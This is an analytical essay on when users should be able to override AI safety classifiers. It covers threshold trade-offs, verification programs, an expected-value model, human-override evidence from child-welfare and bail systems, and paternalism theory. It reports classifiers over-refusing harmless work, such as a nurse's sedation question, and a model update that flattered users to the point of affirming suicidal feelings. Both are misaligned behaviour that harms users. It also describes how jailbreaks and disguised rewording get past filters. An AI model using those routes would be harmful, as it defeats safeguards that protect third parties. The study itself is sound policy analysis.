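# When Users Should Be Allowed to Overrule an AI Safety Classifier

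## What a safety classifier does and what it means to overrule it

Companies that sell access to large AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, run safety classifiers alongside those models. A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the main model or built around it, that checks whether a request, an answer or an action is dangerous. When it flags something, the product may stop, hand the job to a weaker model, or restrict the user's account. Classifiers sometimes flag things that are safe and miss things that are dangerous. A person overrides a classifier by choosing to go ahead with what it flagged, through a route the system provides. Products differ a great deal in whether they offer such a route and to whom.

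Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into such a block in April 2026. Helton, who works in security, had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and a hook is a script that git runs automatically at a set moment, such as just before it saves a change. The question was harmless, but Helton received an error message saying that the request had "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content".

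The message also gave Helton several options: edit the request, start a new session on a different task, switch to an older model, or fill in a form for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the limits for people with a legitimate security job. Helton filled in the form, and Anthropic granted access a few days later. Only the form leads to an override. Editing the request submits a new one to the same classifier, and switching models gets an answer from a different system, so neither changes the verdict on the original request.

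### What the classifier reads

The simplest classifiers read only the user's prompt, while others also read the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It assesses the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it. Each check includes the prompt, because some answers look harmless without the question that produced them. Running a check like this on everything takes a lot of computation, so the final system has two stages. A lightweight probe screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic describes the probe as looking at the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). The probe can be oversensitive because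 its flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

A classifier may also check content the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. A document written by a stranger can therefore trigger a flag.

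When the model works as an agent, running commands or operating other software by itself, its proposed actions also need to be judged. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises businesses that build security agents to compare each proposed step with what they have authorised, deny steps that fall outside it, and hold ambiguous or high-risk ones for a human.

Two people can also type the same sentence and get different results because of their account histories. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes filters that the company may make more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and relax after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI runs extra checks on accounts that have recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems classify as risky. For some models, those checks can temporarily apply to every request from the account, on any subject.

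### The score, the threshold and the two kinds of error

Many classifiers produce a number that somebody must turn into a decision. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a beginners' machine learning lesson, explains this with spam. The classifier gives each email a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it is spam. The operator picks a threshold, and every email above it goes to the spam folder. Emails scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both go there if the threshold is 0.5, but only the second does if it is 0.95.

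The score need not reflect how severe the harm would be, so something trivial can score high. Google's *Safety settings*, the documentation for filters on its Gemini models, compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, though a reader may well find the second more severe. These filters block content based on probability alone.

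A false positive is a harmless request or action that the classifier flags. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which a crude filter flags because of the word "bomb". *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious case. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, rejected a question about which infusion rates of fentanyl and midazolam depress a patient's breathing in intensive care, and how clinicians can prevent it. The question came from the researchers' test set, but an intensive-care nurse might need to know the answer. A false negative is a harmful request or action that the classifier lets through. For example, Llama Guard passed a question about drugging somebody's drink.

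Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The scores below are invented.

| Request | Harmful? | Score | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write working ransomware | Yes | 0.95 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Nurse's question about sedation | No | 0.80 | Allowed | False positive | False positive |
| Poisoning question posed as homework | Yes | 0.65 | False negative | Blocked | Blocked |
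| How not to bomb a test | No | 0.40 | Allowed | Allowed | False positive |
| Pancake recipe | No | 0.02 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

With the threshold at 0.9, both the nurse and the poisoner get answers. Lowering it to 0.6 blocks them both, and lowering it to 0.3 also blocks the student without stopping any more malicious users. No threshold sorts all five requests correctly, because the nurse's question scores higher than the poisoner's. An override could let the nurse get an answer while the threshold stays at 0.6, provided that the poisoner can't use it too.

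Reducing one type of error usually increases the other, and each further reduction usually causes a larger increase. In a made-up example from *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018), cutting one error rate from 0.3% to 0.2% raises the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, and cutting it again to 0.1% raises the other to 2%. Designers therefore have to choose which error to favour. By Bursztein's account, Gmail's designers decided that losing a good email was worse than seeing some spam, so they accepted a false negative rate of 0.1% to get false positives down to 0.05%.

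AI safety classifiers differ widely on this scale. In tests by Li and colleagues, a small version of Llama Guard blocked 98.6% of 1,100 harmful medical questions and about 7% of 1,000 harmless clinical ones. OpenAI's moderation classifier blocked 46% of the harmful questions and 0.2% of the harmless ones.

A better classifier can reduce both errors, which no change of threshold can do. *Safety-Flag* (2026) ran several systems on identical items. General-purpose language models averaged a false-alarm rate of 32.9% and missed 18.2% of harmful items, while WildGuard, a model built for this task, had a false-alarm rate of 13.1% and missed 10.9%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor, and was harder to defeat. Someone still has to choose the threshold, however good the classifier is, and the right choice depends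 on how rare harmful requests are and how much harm each kind of error does.

### What can follow a flag

A flag does not prove that anyone did anything wrong. OpenAI tells users that its notices come from automated systems and do not by themselves mean it has found a policy violation. Sometimes the only effect is a delay while another check runs, and the answer then appears as normal.

If the classifier flags an exchange, the usual result is a refusal. Businesses that connect their own software to Anthropic's models get an empty or unfinished answer, typically with a label naming the policy area involved. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five such areas and warns that, in four of them, including cybersecurity and biology, harmless or beneficial work can also trigger the classifier.

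Fallback is a milder outcome, in which the product sends the flagged request to a less capable or more cautious model instead of refusing it. For example, when someone asks Claude Opus 5.5 a biology question whose answer could be used for good or harm, the older Opus 5 may answer instead. Anthropic notifies the user when this happens and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can turn off the automatic switch, in which case a flag pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to the weaker model themselves. They still cannot have Opus 5.5 answer the flagged message as written.

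The notice matters because nobody can contest a flag they don't know about. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for giving its model Claude Fable 5 some safeguards that users could not see. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that invisible safeguards had allowed it to launch faster with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would fall back visibly from then on.

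Repeated flags can lead to action against the account. When an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If such requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

### The range of override rights

A soft block is one that the affected user can lift alone. A hard block is one that the user cannot lift alone, although in some cases a third party can. Within these two kinds the user's position varies a good deal, roughly in this order from most freedom to least:

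- The user dismisses the flag at no cost. A spam folder works like this, since anyone who finds a wanted email there can simply open it.
- The user dismisses the flag but pays for it with some friction, meaning any time, effort, money or explanation that the override costs. A box that demands a reason before the user can continue is one form.
- An administrator, supervisor or other third party lifts the block. For the user this is a hard block, and how hard depends on whether that person is at the next desk or in another company.
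- The user gets the block lifted by proving who they are or what the work is for. The result is verified access, looser limits for people or organisations whose identity or purpose somebody has checked. Helton's form led here. As of October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers of access, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access.
- The user appeals afterwards. This may restore an account or remove a restriction, but it comes too late for the task that the classifier interrupted.
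- The user can do nothing. Google's protections against content that endangers children are always on, and no setting changes them.

Users often appeal, but most appeals fail. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. Some of those bans did not begin with a safety classifier; for example, Anthropic also bans accounts created in countries it does not serve. OpenAI lets users appeal even a warning, through a link in the warning email.

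Clicking thumbs-down on a wrongly blocked answer may help OpenAI improve its systems, but it does not immediately remove the extra checks on the account. The feedback button is therefore not an appeal, though the two can look alike on the screen.

One product can include several of these rights. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* puts blocked activities with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, in a separate category, and users cannot apply through the ordinary form to have that block adjusted. Helton's approval covered "dual-use" security work, which can serve both attackers and defenders, and excluded ransomware.

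### The user, the business and the maker

So far "the user" has meant the person at the keyboard, but that person often reaches the model through a product that a business has built on it. The person, the business and the company that made the model may each have different rights to override the same classifier.

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses an assistant built on Gemini and switches on Google's filter for dangerous content. A nurse asks about sedation and gets a refusal. The hospital can change the filter, but the nurse can't. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, whoever builds the application can choose the level at which blocking starts for each category of harm, or turn that category's filter off. Only Google can change the built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

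Other makers divide control between themselves and the business differently. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer on the older version of its Foundry platform for running AI models may make the filters stricter or more lenient, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn them off. Only "managed customers" may apply for that approval, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones. Anthropic lets a business name up to three models from Anthropic's list of permitted models to take over refused requests.

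The business can also lose access because of what its users do. When OpenAI detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may suspend the whole organisation. If the organisation attaches an identifier to each request showing which user sent it, OpenAI can suspend that user instead. For GPT-5, OpenAI may block an identifier after a serious violation, and it says it cannot currently unblock one, so neither the user nor the business can overrule the block.

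### Overrides and jailbreaks

A user can also try to get past a classifier without the provider's permission, by jailbreaking the model. Cunningham and colleagues define jailbreaks as prompting strategies that aim to circumvent a model's safeguards and extract harmful information. An override differs because the provider builds it and sets the conditions for its use.

Overriding a classifier differs from bypassing it because the user has permission, whatever their intentions. A nurse who disguises the sedation question so that the classifier fails to recognise it is bypassing the safeguard, even though the question is harmless. A poisoner who clicks "continue anyway" on a soft block has used an authorised override for a terrible purpose. Someone who lies on a verification form similarly misuses a legitimate route.

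People most easily confuse overrides with jailbreaks when a user rewords a request. OpenAI suggests that users whose permitted request fails try again with a narrower scope, leaving out exploit details or laboratory procedures that the task does not need. This is neither an override nor a jailbreak, because the user is asking for less and the classifier evaluates the new request on its own content. Rewording becomes a jailbreak when the user still wants everything in the original request and changes the wording only to hide that.

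## When an override does more good than harm: a calculation

Whether an override is worth offering depends on how many people like the nurse use it, how many like the poisoner do, and how much good or harm each use could do. The calculation below treats the override as a second classifier. After the first classifier flags requests, users sort the flagged ones again by going ahead with some and giving up on others.

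The calculation uses five quantities:

- p is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.
- B is the loss from blocking a harmless request.
- H is the harm from letting a harmful request through.
- a is the share of harmless flagged requests that users override.
- m is the share of harmful flagged requests that users override.

Compare an override with a hard block, for one average flagged request. The chance that the request is harmless and the user overrides is (1 − p)a, and each such override saves B. The chance that it is harmful and the user overrides is pm, and each of those costs H. The override therefore pays when

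(1 − p)aB > pmH

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)mB gives

a/m > pH / ((1 − p)B)

The left side, a/m, measures how well users' decisions to override separate harmless requests from harmful ones. If 60% of harmless users override and 10% of malicious ones do, a/m is 6. The right side is the threshold that a/m must exceed. It rises when more of the flagged requests are harmful, and when the harm grows relative to the loss from a wrong block.

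Friction in the override process usually burdens honest users too. If the burden on each one who overrides is c, in the same units as B, an override saves only B − c, and the condition becomes (1 − p)a(B − c) > pmH. Users who start the process and give up also lose time, which must be subtracted from the total. Friction can still be worthwhile if it deters malicious users more than honest ones, because it then raises a/m.

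Somebody has to choose B and H, because no dataset contains them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, similarly argues that where to draw the line between high and low risk is a question of values. The choice can differ a lot even within one company. Gmail prefers to let some spam through, which means that B is larger than H. When somebody is locked out of an account, Bursztein treats letting a hacker in as out of the question, so H is far larger than B and the system has to turn away some real owners.

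### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. That makes 950 correct flags and 4,995 false positives, so p, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is about 16%. Roughly five out of six requests it stops are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

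We set B at 1, so the other figures are in units of one wrongly blocked request. The table compares an override with a hard block, before subtracting friction.

| H | a | m | a/m | Bar to clear | Saved | Harm done | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.38 | 3,996 | 1,140 | +2,856 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 3.8 | 3,996 | 15,200 | −11,204 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 3.8 | 2,997 | 1,900 | +1,097 |
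| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 3,000 | 1,902 | 1,499 | 950 | +549 |

When H is 2, the override does much more good than harm, even though 60% of malicious users take it. But it does so only by undoing most of a block that should not exist in this case. Removing the block entirely would produce 4,995 in benefits and 1,900 in harm, a net gain of 3,095, which is more than the override achieves.

With H at 20, the block is worthwhile because it prevents 19,000 of harm and causes 4,995. If 80% of both harmless and malicious users click through, the override removes 80% of that net benefit. If 60% of harmless users but only 10% of malicious ones complete it, the override adds 1,097 to the net benefit. If friction causes a loss of 0.2 for each harmless user who overrides, a fifth of the loss from being blocked, that gain falls to 498. At a loss of about 0.37 per user, it disappears.

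With H at 10,000 and 30% of harmless users overriding, the override does more good than harm only if fewer than about 1 in 6,300 malicious users get through. A plain "continue anyway" button is very unlikely to keep the rate that low.

A company can't tell which row it is in by counting overrides. In the third row, users override 52% of all flagged requests. If 52% of each group overrode them, the count would be the same, but the override would lose about 7,300 instead of gaining 1,097. The company needs to know who is overriding, so it has to investigate at least a sample of the requests.

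### What the user has to know

Suppose the company has set the threshold correctly for its chosen B and H. If a request has probability q of being harmful, blocking it prevents qH of expected harm and loses (1 − q)B of expected benefit. The classifier should therefore block whenever q is above B/(B + H). With B at 1, that threshold is 33% when H is 2, about 4.8% when H is 20, and about 0.01% when H is 10,000. When the threshold is very low, most requests just above it are harmless. Designers block them on purpose, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

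If the threshold follows this rule, blocking any flagged request has a better expected outcome than allowing it, given the information used to compute its score. If users know nothing relevant beyond that information, they will override harmless and harmful requests with the same score at the same rate, and the average override will do more harm than good. Overrides can help only if users can tell harmless requests from harmful ones with the same score. To do that, they need private information, meaning relevant facts that the classifier lacks.

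Classifiers that make poor use of their input are an exception. A filter that reacts to the word "bomb" receives the whole sentence, and a student can correct its mistake just by considering the other words. Improving the filter would also fix the mistake.

People who use AI products nearly always have some private information, because they know why they are asking. The trouble is that the poisoner knows too, and won't use that knowledge to hold back. For deliberate misuse, private information helps only if something about the override makes honest and malicious users behave differently. Accidents are easier. If a coding agent is about to delete the wrong folder, its user doesn't want that to happen, and knowing which folder matters may be enough. (If the user is the only person at risk, there is also the question of consent.)

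### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

For years, child-welfare agencies and criminal courts have given officials algorithmic scores and let them overrule those scores. Researchers have used records from these agencies and courts to check whether officials are right when they overrule a score.

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records. It estimated how likely a child was to be later removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or higher, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. For a while a software fault fed wrong inputs, often zeros, into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault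 to compare the score screeners saw with the score the tool should have shown, across 11,802 reports.

The screeners were good at spotting risks that the tool had missed. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Of the investigated cases, the county provided services in more than half of those that were under-scored and 15% of the others, so the screeners' extra suspicion seems to have been justified.

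They were worse at dismissing false alarms, which is the closer parallel to overriding a block. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory flag, and 57% of those where the flag was a mistake. If not investigating counts as an override, they overrode 43% of the false flags and at most 34% of the correct ones, which makes a/m at least 1.26. The comparison is rough, because a wrongly flagged child was not necessarily safe. Still, a ratio of 1.26 would exceed the 0.38 required in the first row of the table and be well below the 3.8 required in the next two. The ratio could be much higher than 1.26 if a large share of the displayed flags were mistaken.

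De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that screeners heard the call and could look up the records. Hearing the call gave them private information that even a working tool would have lacked, but a working tool would have used the correct records too. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch a broken classifier, but weaker evidence that they can outperform a working one.

In a follow-up, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) ran regressions on 23,626 reports from before and after the county adopted the tool. They again found that screeners appropriately overrode the tool in most cases, though screeners were slightly more likely to go along with it where closing a case needed a supervisor's approval. They warn that the fault did not occur at random, so the wrongly scored cases may have differed in other ways that the screeners were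 reacting to.

Overrides also affected who bore the errors. The calculation leaves this out because it only adds up totals. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the Allegheny tool's decisions on its own would have been more racially unequal than the workers' decisions were.

### Bail judges and a working score

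The evidence on judges is much less favorable. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention until trial. The judges overruled 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

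A judge can overrule the algorithm for two reasons. She may accept its ranking of defendants by risk but want to release more of them, or she may think the ranking is wrong. Only the second kind of override could show that she knows something the algorithm's scores don't reflect. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues estimated how many defendants would have missed a court date or been arrested for a new crime if the algorithm had released the same share as each judge, starting with the lowest scores. They compared that number with the judge's actual results.

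That is hard to answer because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar mixes of defendants. The researchers could estimate the missing outcomes by comparing misconduct under stricter and more lenient judges and extending the trend to a judge who released everybody.

They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 69% did worse than they would have by picking defendants at random, although that estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points.

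The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on the measures it used. The difference seems to lie in how they handled information outside the score. Weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. When surveyed, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

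So having information that the algorithm lacks isn't enough. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that an algorithm doesn't have from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. Someone who overrules a score may be acting on either. These judges also had fairly little information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The report included some details that the algorithm didn't use, but the judges had nothing like the screeners' phone calls.

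### What later studies found

By contrast, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests that a judge can make better decisions than an algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, in which chance determined whether the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Following it automatically would have made decisions worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would not have offended. But seeing it did not improve the judge's decisions, and there was no sign that it led to more correct overrides. This trial tested a different algorithm in a different place, and the value of letting people overrule a classifier depends on how good the classifier is, as well as on the people.

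Trials in child protection have been more encouraging. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether teams of social workers could see a risk score when choosing which families to investigate, with a sample of 4,681. The workers kept full discretion. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 29% among the children whose teams had access to the score. These teams also picked out children who later came to little harm despite high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest they did this by talking more about the new allegation and about who had custody, neither of which the score covered. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the score did at least as well as the score alone could have done at its best, though the estimate is imprecise.

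*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score and kept their discretion directed more services to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials tested the effect of giving people a score, but neither included a group that had to follow it, so they can't directly measure the effect of letting people overrule it.

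People may also believe they have private information when they don't. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings about 207 referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, some of which included a risk score. Workers tended to discount scores that clashed with their own view, saying that the algorithm lacked context or relied too heavily on the past. The study found only two instances of a high score changing a decision. The workers may often have been right, but they would probably have given the same reasons if they were wrong.

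All these officials were judging other people's cases, whereas a user blocked by an AI classifier is judging their own, with better information than any screener and a much stronger reason to approve it. The studies are therefore most useful for predicting what happens when the user is honest or when a supervisor decides whether to override. They can't be used to estimate m for people who intend harm.

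### Where the calculation breaks down

The values of p and m can change because attackers respond to the override. Once they know it exists, more of them may try it, and they may get better at using it. In the third row of the table, the gain disappears if m rises from 10% to 16%. A company that measures m in the first month after launch may get a figure that is far too low.

Rare catastrophes are even harder to assess, because small errors in the inputs change the answer. In the last row, the override gains 549 if H is 10,000 and loses about 400 if H is 20,000. Nobody can estimate the harm from, say, help with a biological weapon to within a factor of two. The required m of 0.0001 is also nearly impossible to check. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher, the company would have to observe about 30,000 malicious attempts with no successful overrides, and recognise every attempt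 as malicious. For these harms, the formula is mostly useful for showing how strong the evidence for an override would have to be.

The calculation also assumes that blocked users don't seek help elsewhere. A malicious user may get the same help from another product, in which case the block prevents less than H. If half of them would succeed elsewhere, the effective H in the third row drops from 20 to 10 and the gain from the override rises from 1,097 to 2,047. A blocked nurse may also turn to another product, perhaps one that gives worse answers about sedation, and then the wrong block does more harm than B. Both effects favour offering an override, but much less so when the dangerous help is hard to find elsewhere. Some users stay with the product but switch the protection off altogether, and then the classifier can't catch even the mistakes they would have wanted it to stop.

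## Risk to oneself and risk to others

The calculation counts a harm the same way no matter who suffers it. Many people would object that a climber who asks how to scale a cliff without ropes has the right to risk their own life, while someone who asks how to poison a colleague has no right to risk the colleague's. If this objection is right, users should have much more freedom to override a classifier when it protects only them.

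### Mill, Feinberg and Dworkin

The classic version of this argument comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may compel an adult to do or not do something only to prevent harm to other people, a rule now known as the harm principle. A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compulsion, though others may still advise, warn or plead with them.

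Mill's view that people should be free to risk harm to themselves excludes children and makes exceptions for some adults who don't understand what they are doing. His example is a man about to step onto a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may grab him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

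The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed these exceptions into a theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits interfering with a choice that endangers only the chooser if the choice is substantially involuntary, or if a brief interruption is needed to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also protects competent adults from choices they make freely and with full information. Feinberg defended the soft kind and rejected the hard kind. Coercion, manipulation, ignorance, mental incapacity and passing states such as panic or drunkenness make a choice less voluntary. He also wanted the standard for voluntariness to rise with the stakes, so that an irreversible risk requires a more clearly voluntary choice than a small one.

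Gerald Dworkin's *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry defines paternalism as interfering with another's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes this will be good for them. By this definition, a block that users asked for in advance isn't paternalistic, and neither is one that a company imposes to protect itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A block imposed for that reason may be reasonable, but the company can't defend it by pointing to the user's welfare.

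A company might also deny that it interferes with anyone's liberty. Mill was mainly worried about compulsion, and a chatbot that refuses to plan a climb leaves the climber free to buy a guidebook. This reply is fair when users know about the refusal and have other sources. It is much weaker when a product substitutes a different answer without telling them, because they don't know to look elsewhere.

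### One request from five people

Suppose five people ask a chatbot to plan a ten-day water fast. Long fasts can be dangerous, so a classifier flags all five requests.

The first is a healthy adult who has read about the risks of the fast and still wants to do it. Mill and Feinberg would both have the chatbot warn this person and then let them continue, which means a soft block. A hard paternalist might not let them override the block, since the fast could do serious damage.

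The second is 13. Neither philosopher would give a child the final say, though a parent or doctor might reasonably lift the block.

The third is in a mental health crisis and wants to be hurt. Feinberg's view permits a block for as long as the crisis lasts. A "continue anyway" button would be little help, because the crisis affects the decision to press it as much as it affected the original request.

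The fourth has diabetes and has been deceived by a website that sells fasting as a cure. Like the man on the bridge, this person is heading for an outcome they don't want. The right response is to correct the false belief, which a vague warning that fasting "may be unsafe" won't do. If the person understands the facts and still wants to fast, the case becomes much like the first.

The fifth user is planning the fast for an elderly father who can't object. The father isn't part of the conversation and hasn't agreed to the fast, so the harm principle allows a block that the user can't lift, however competent.

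Blocking all five would protect four people but disadvantage the first. In a 1972 article, Dworkin called a restriction "impure" paternalism if it also limits people it isn't meant to benefit. Nearly every safety classifier that protects vulnerable users restricts others in this way.

### Guessing who is competent

The autonomy argument is hard to apply because the classifier may receive the same sentence from all five people. Whether a block is justified depends on age, state of mind, beliefs and who will fast, all of which the classifier has to infer. A rule that lets competent adults override a block still requires somebody to decide who is a competent adult.

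Suppose that 16% of flagged requests would lead to harm, as in the worked example, but that the harm falls only on the user and each harmful request is as bad as 20 wrongly blocked ones. A soft paternalist counts this harm only when the user's choice is not voluntary. If one in ten harmful overrides is not voluntary, H falls from 20 to 2, and the required ratio a/m falls from 3.8 to 0.38. A plain button that everyone presses at the same rate has a ratio of 1, so it would pass easily. But people in crisis may be more determined to override than curious people, so the share that is not voluntary could be higher. If it is half, H is 10, the required ratio is 1.9, and the same button fails.

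Mill would not have accepted this arithmetic as a complete account of his view, because he didn't think any benefit to competent adults, however large, could justify compelling them. But the arithmetic does show why a company that agrees with him in principle could disagree about the button.

Many harms also affect both the user and other people. If the first person in the example has small children, a serious injury would hurt them too. Mill accepted that an act is no longer purely private when it breaks a definite duty to a particular person. He thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished merely for being drunk. The harm principle would protect almost nothing if any distress to friends and family counted as harm to others, so some limit like this is necessary, but a classifier can't apply it from a single message.

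Information that could hurt either the user or somebody else is harder still. Mill discussed this problem using poisons, which have innocent uses as well as murderous ones. He supported warning labels but opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because a certificate would be expensive and sometimes impossible to get. Instead, he suggested that sellers record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Honest buyers could still get what they needed, and the records would help investigators trace a poisoner. Logging overrides would work similarly, although many people might avoid asking about an embarrassing medical problem if they had to identify themselves first.

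### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025 OpenAI tried to protect users in distress without refusing to answer them. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models depending on the conversation. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, even if the user had picked a different model. It chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

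By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system and users were complaining. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The trigger he described, conversations that touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", was broader than the one in the original announcement. The router judged each message separately and switched models only temporarily. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

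The Decoder, a technology news site, reported one user's technical analysis of which messages triggered the router. The router often sent even harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model, along with questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness. A second model seemed to handle requests that might involve something illegal. Other users got similar results, but they were all inferring the router's behavior from outside, and their results don't show what share of ordinary conversations it redirected.

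Users couldn't turn the system off. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". Many were paying for access to a particular model, often GPT-4o, and thought adults should be able to decide how much risk to accept. Others compared the system to parental controls locked on in a house without children. Turley's reply addressed part of the complaint about secrecy, since users could ask which model was answering, but it didn't let them choose the model.

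Soft paternalism supports the original plan better than the broader one. Someone in acute distress may be unable to make a considered choice, and switching models for one message is a mild intervention. But a person writing about a divorce can be sad and still competent to choose. Feinberg would allow a short interruption to check for competence, but the router switched models without such a check, so competent users couldn't show that the switch was a mistake. OpenAI could have announced each switch and let users reverse it.

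A serious argument against that offer is that people who were especially attached to GPT-4o might have been both the most likely to switch back and the most vulnerable. According to The Decoder, an update in spring 2025 made the model so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI's statements about the router included no figures that could settle whether the people most likely to switch back were also the most vulnerable.

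OpenAI soon made the switch less drastic. Its *Model Release Notes* record that on 3 October it updated GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, to recognise distress and calm people down. The company reported that the model now handled these conversations as well as the slower GPT-5 Thinking, so the router began sending them to GPT-5 Instant when users had chosen a non-reasoning model or automatic selection. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. That figure measures changes to the default model, not the benefit of routing. If a user's chosen model already responds well to distress, there is less reason to switch them to another.

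In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, along with GPT-5 Instant. This ended the dispute over moving users off GPT-4o, though against the wishes of its fans, who could no longer choose it for any conversation. In its release notes up to August 2026, OpenAI announced neither an end to safety routing nor a setting that disables it. OpenAI has also developed "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones in rare, high-risk situations. These could help with the guessing problem, because a message that looks harmless alone may look different given what the same person wrote last week.

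### The adult mode that never launched

While subscribers were objecting to the router, OpenAI was promising adults more freedom. On 14 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT very restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many others. His statement describes impure paternalism well. *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again* (Ekpotu, 2026) recounts his promise to relax most of the restrictions safely, with age checks, and to let verified adults have erotic conversations from December.

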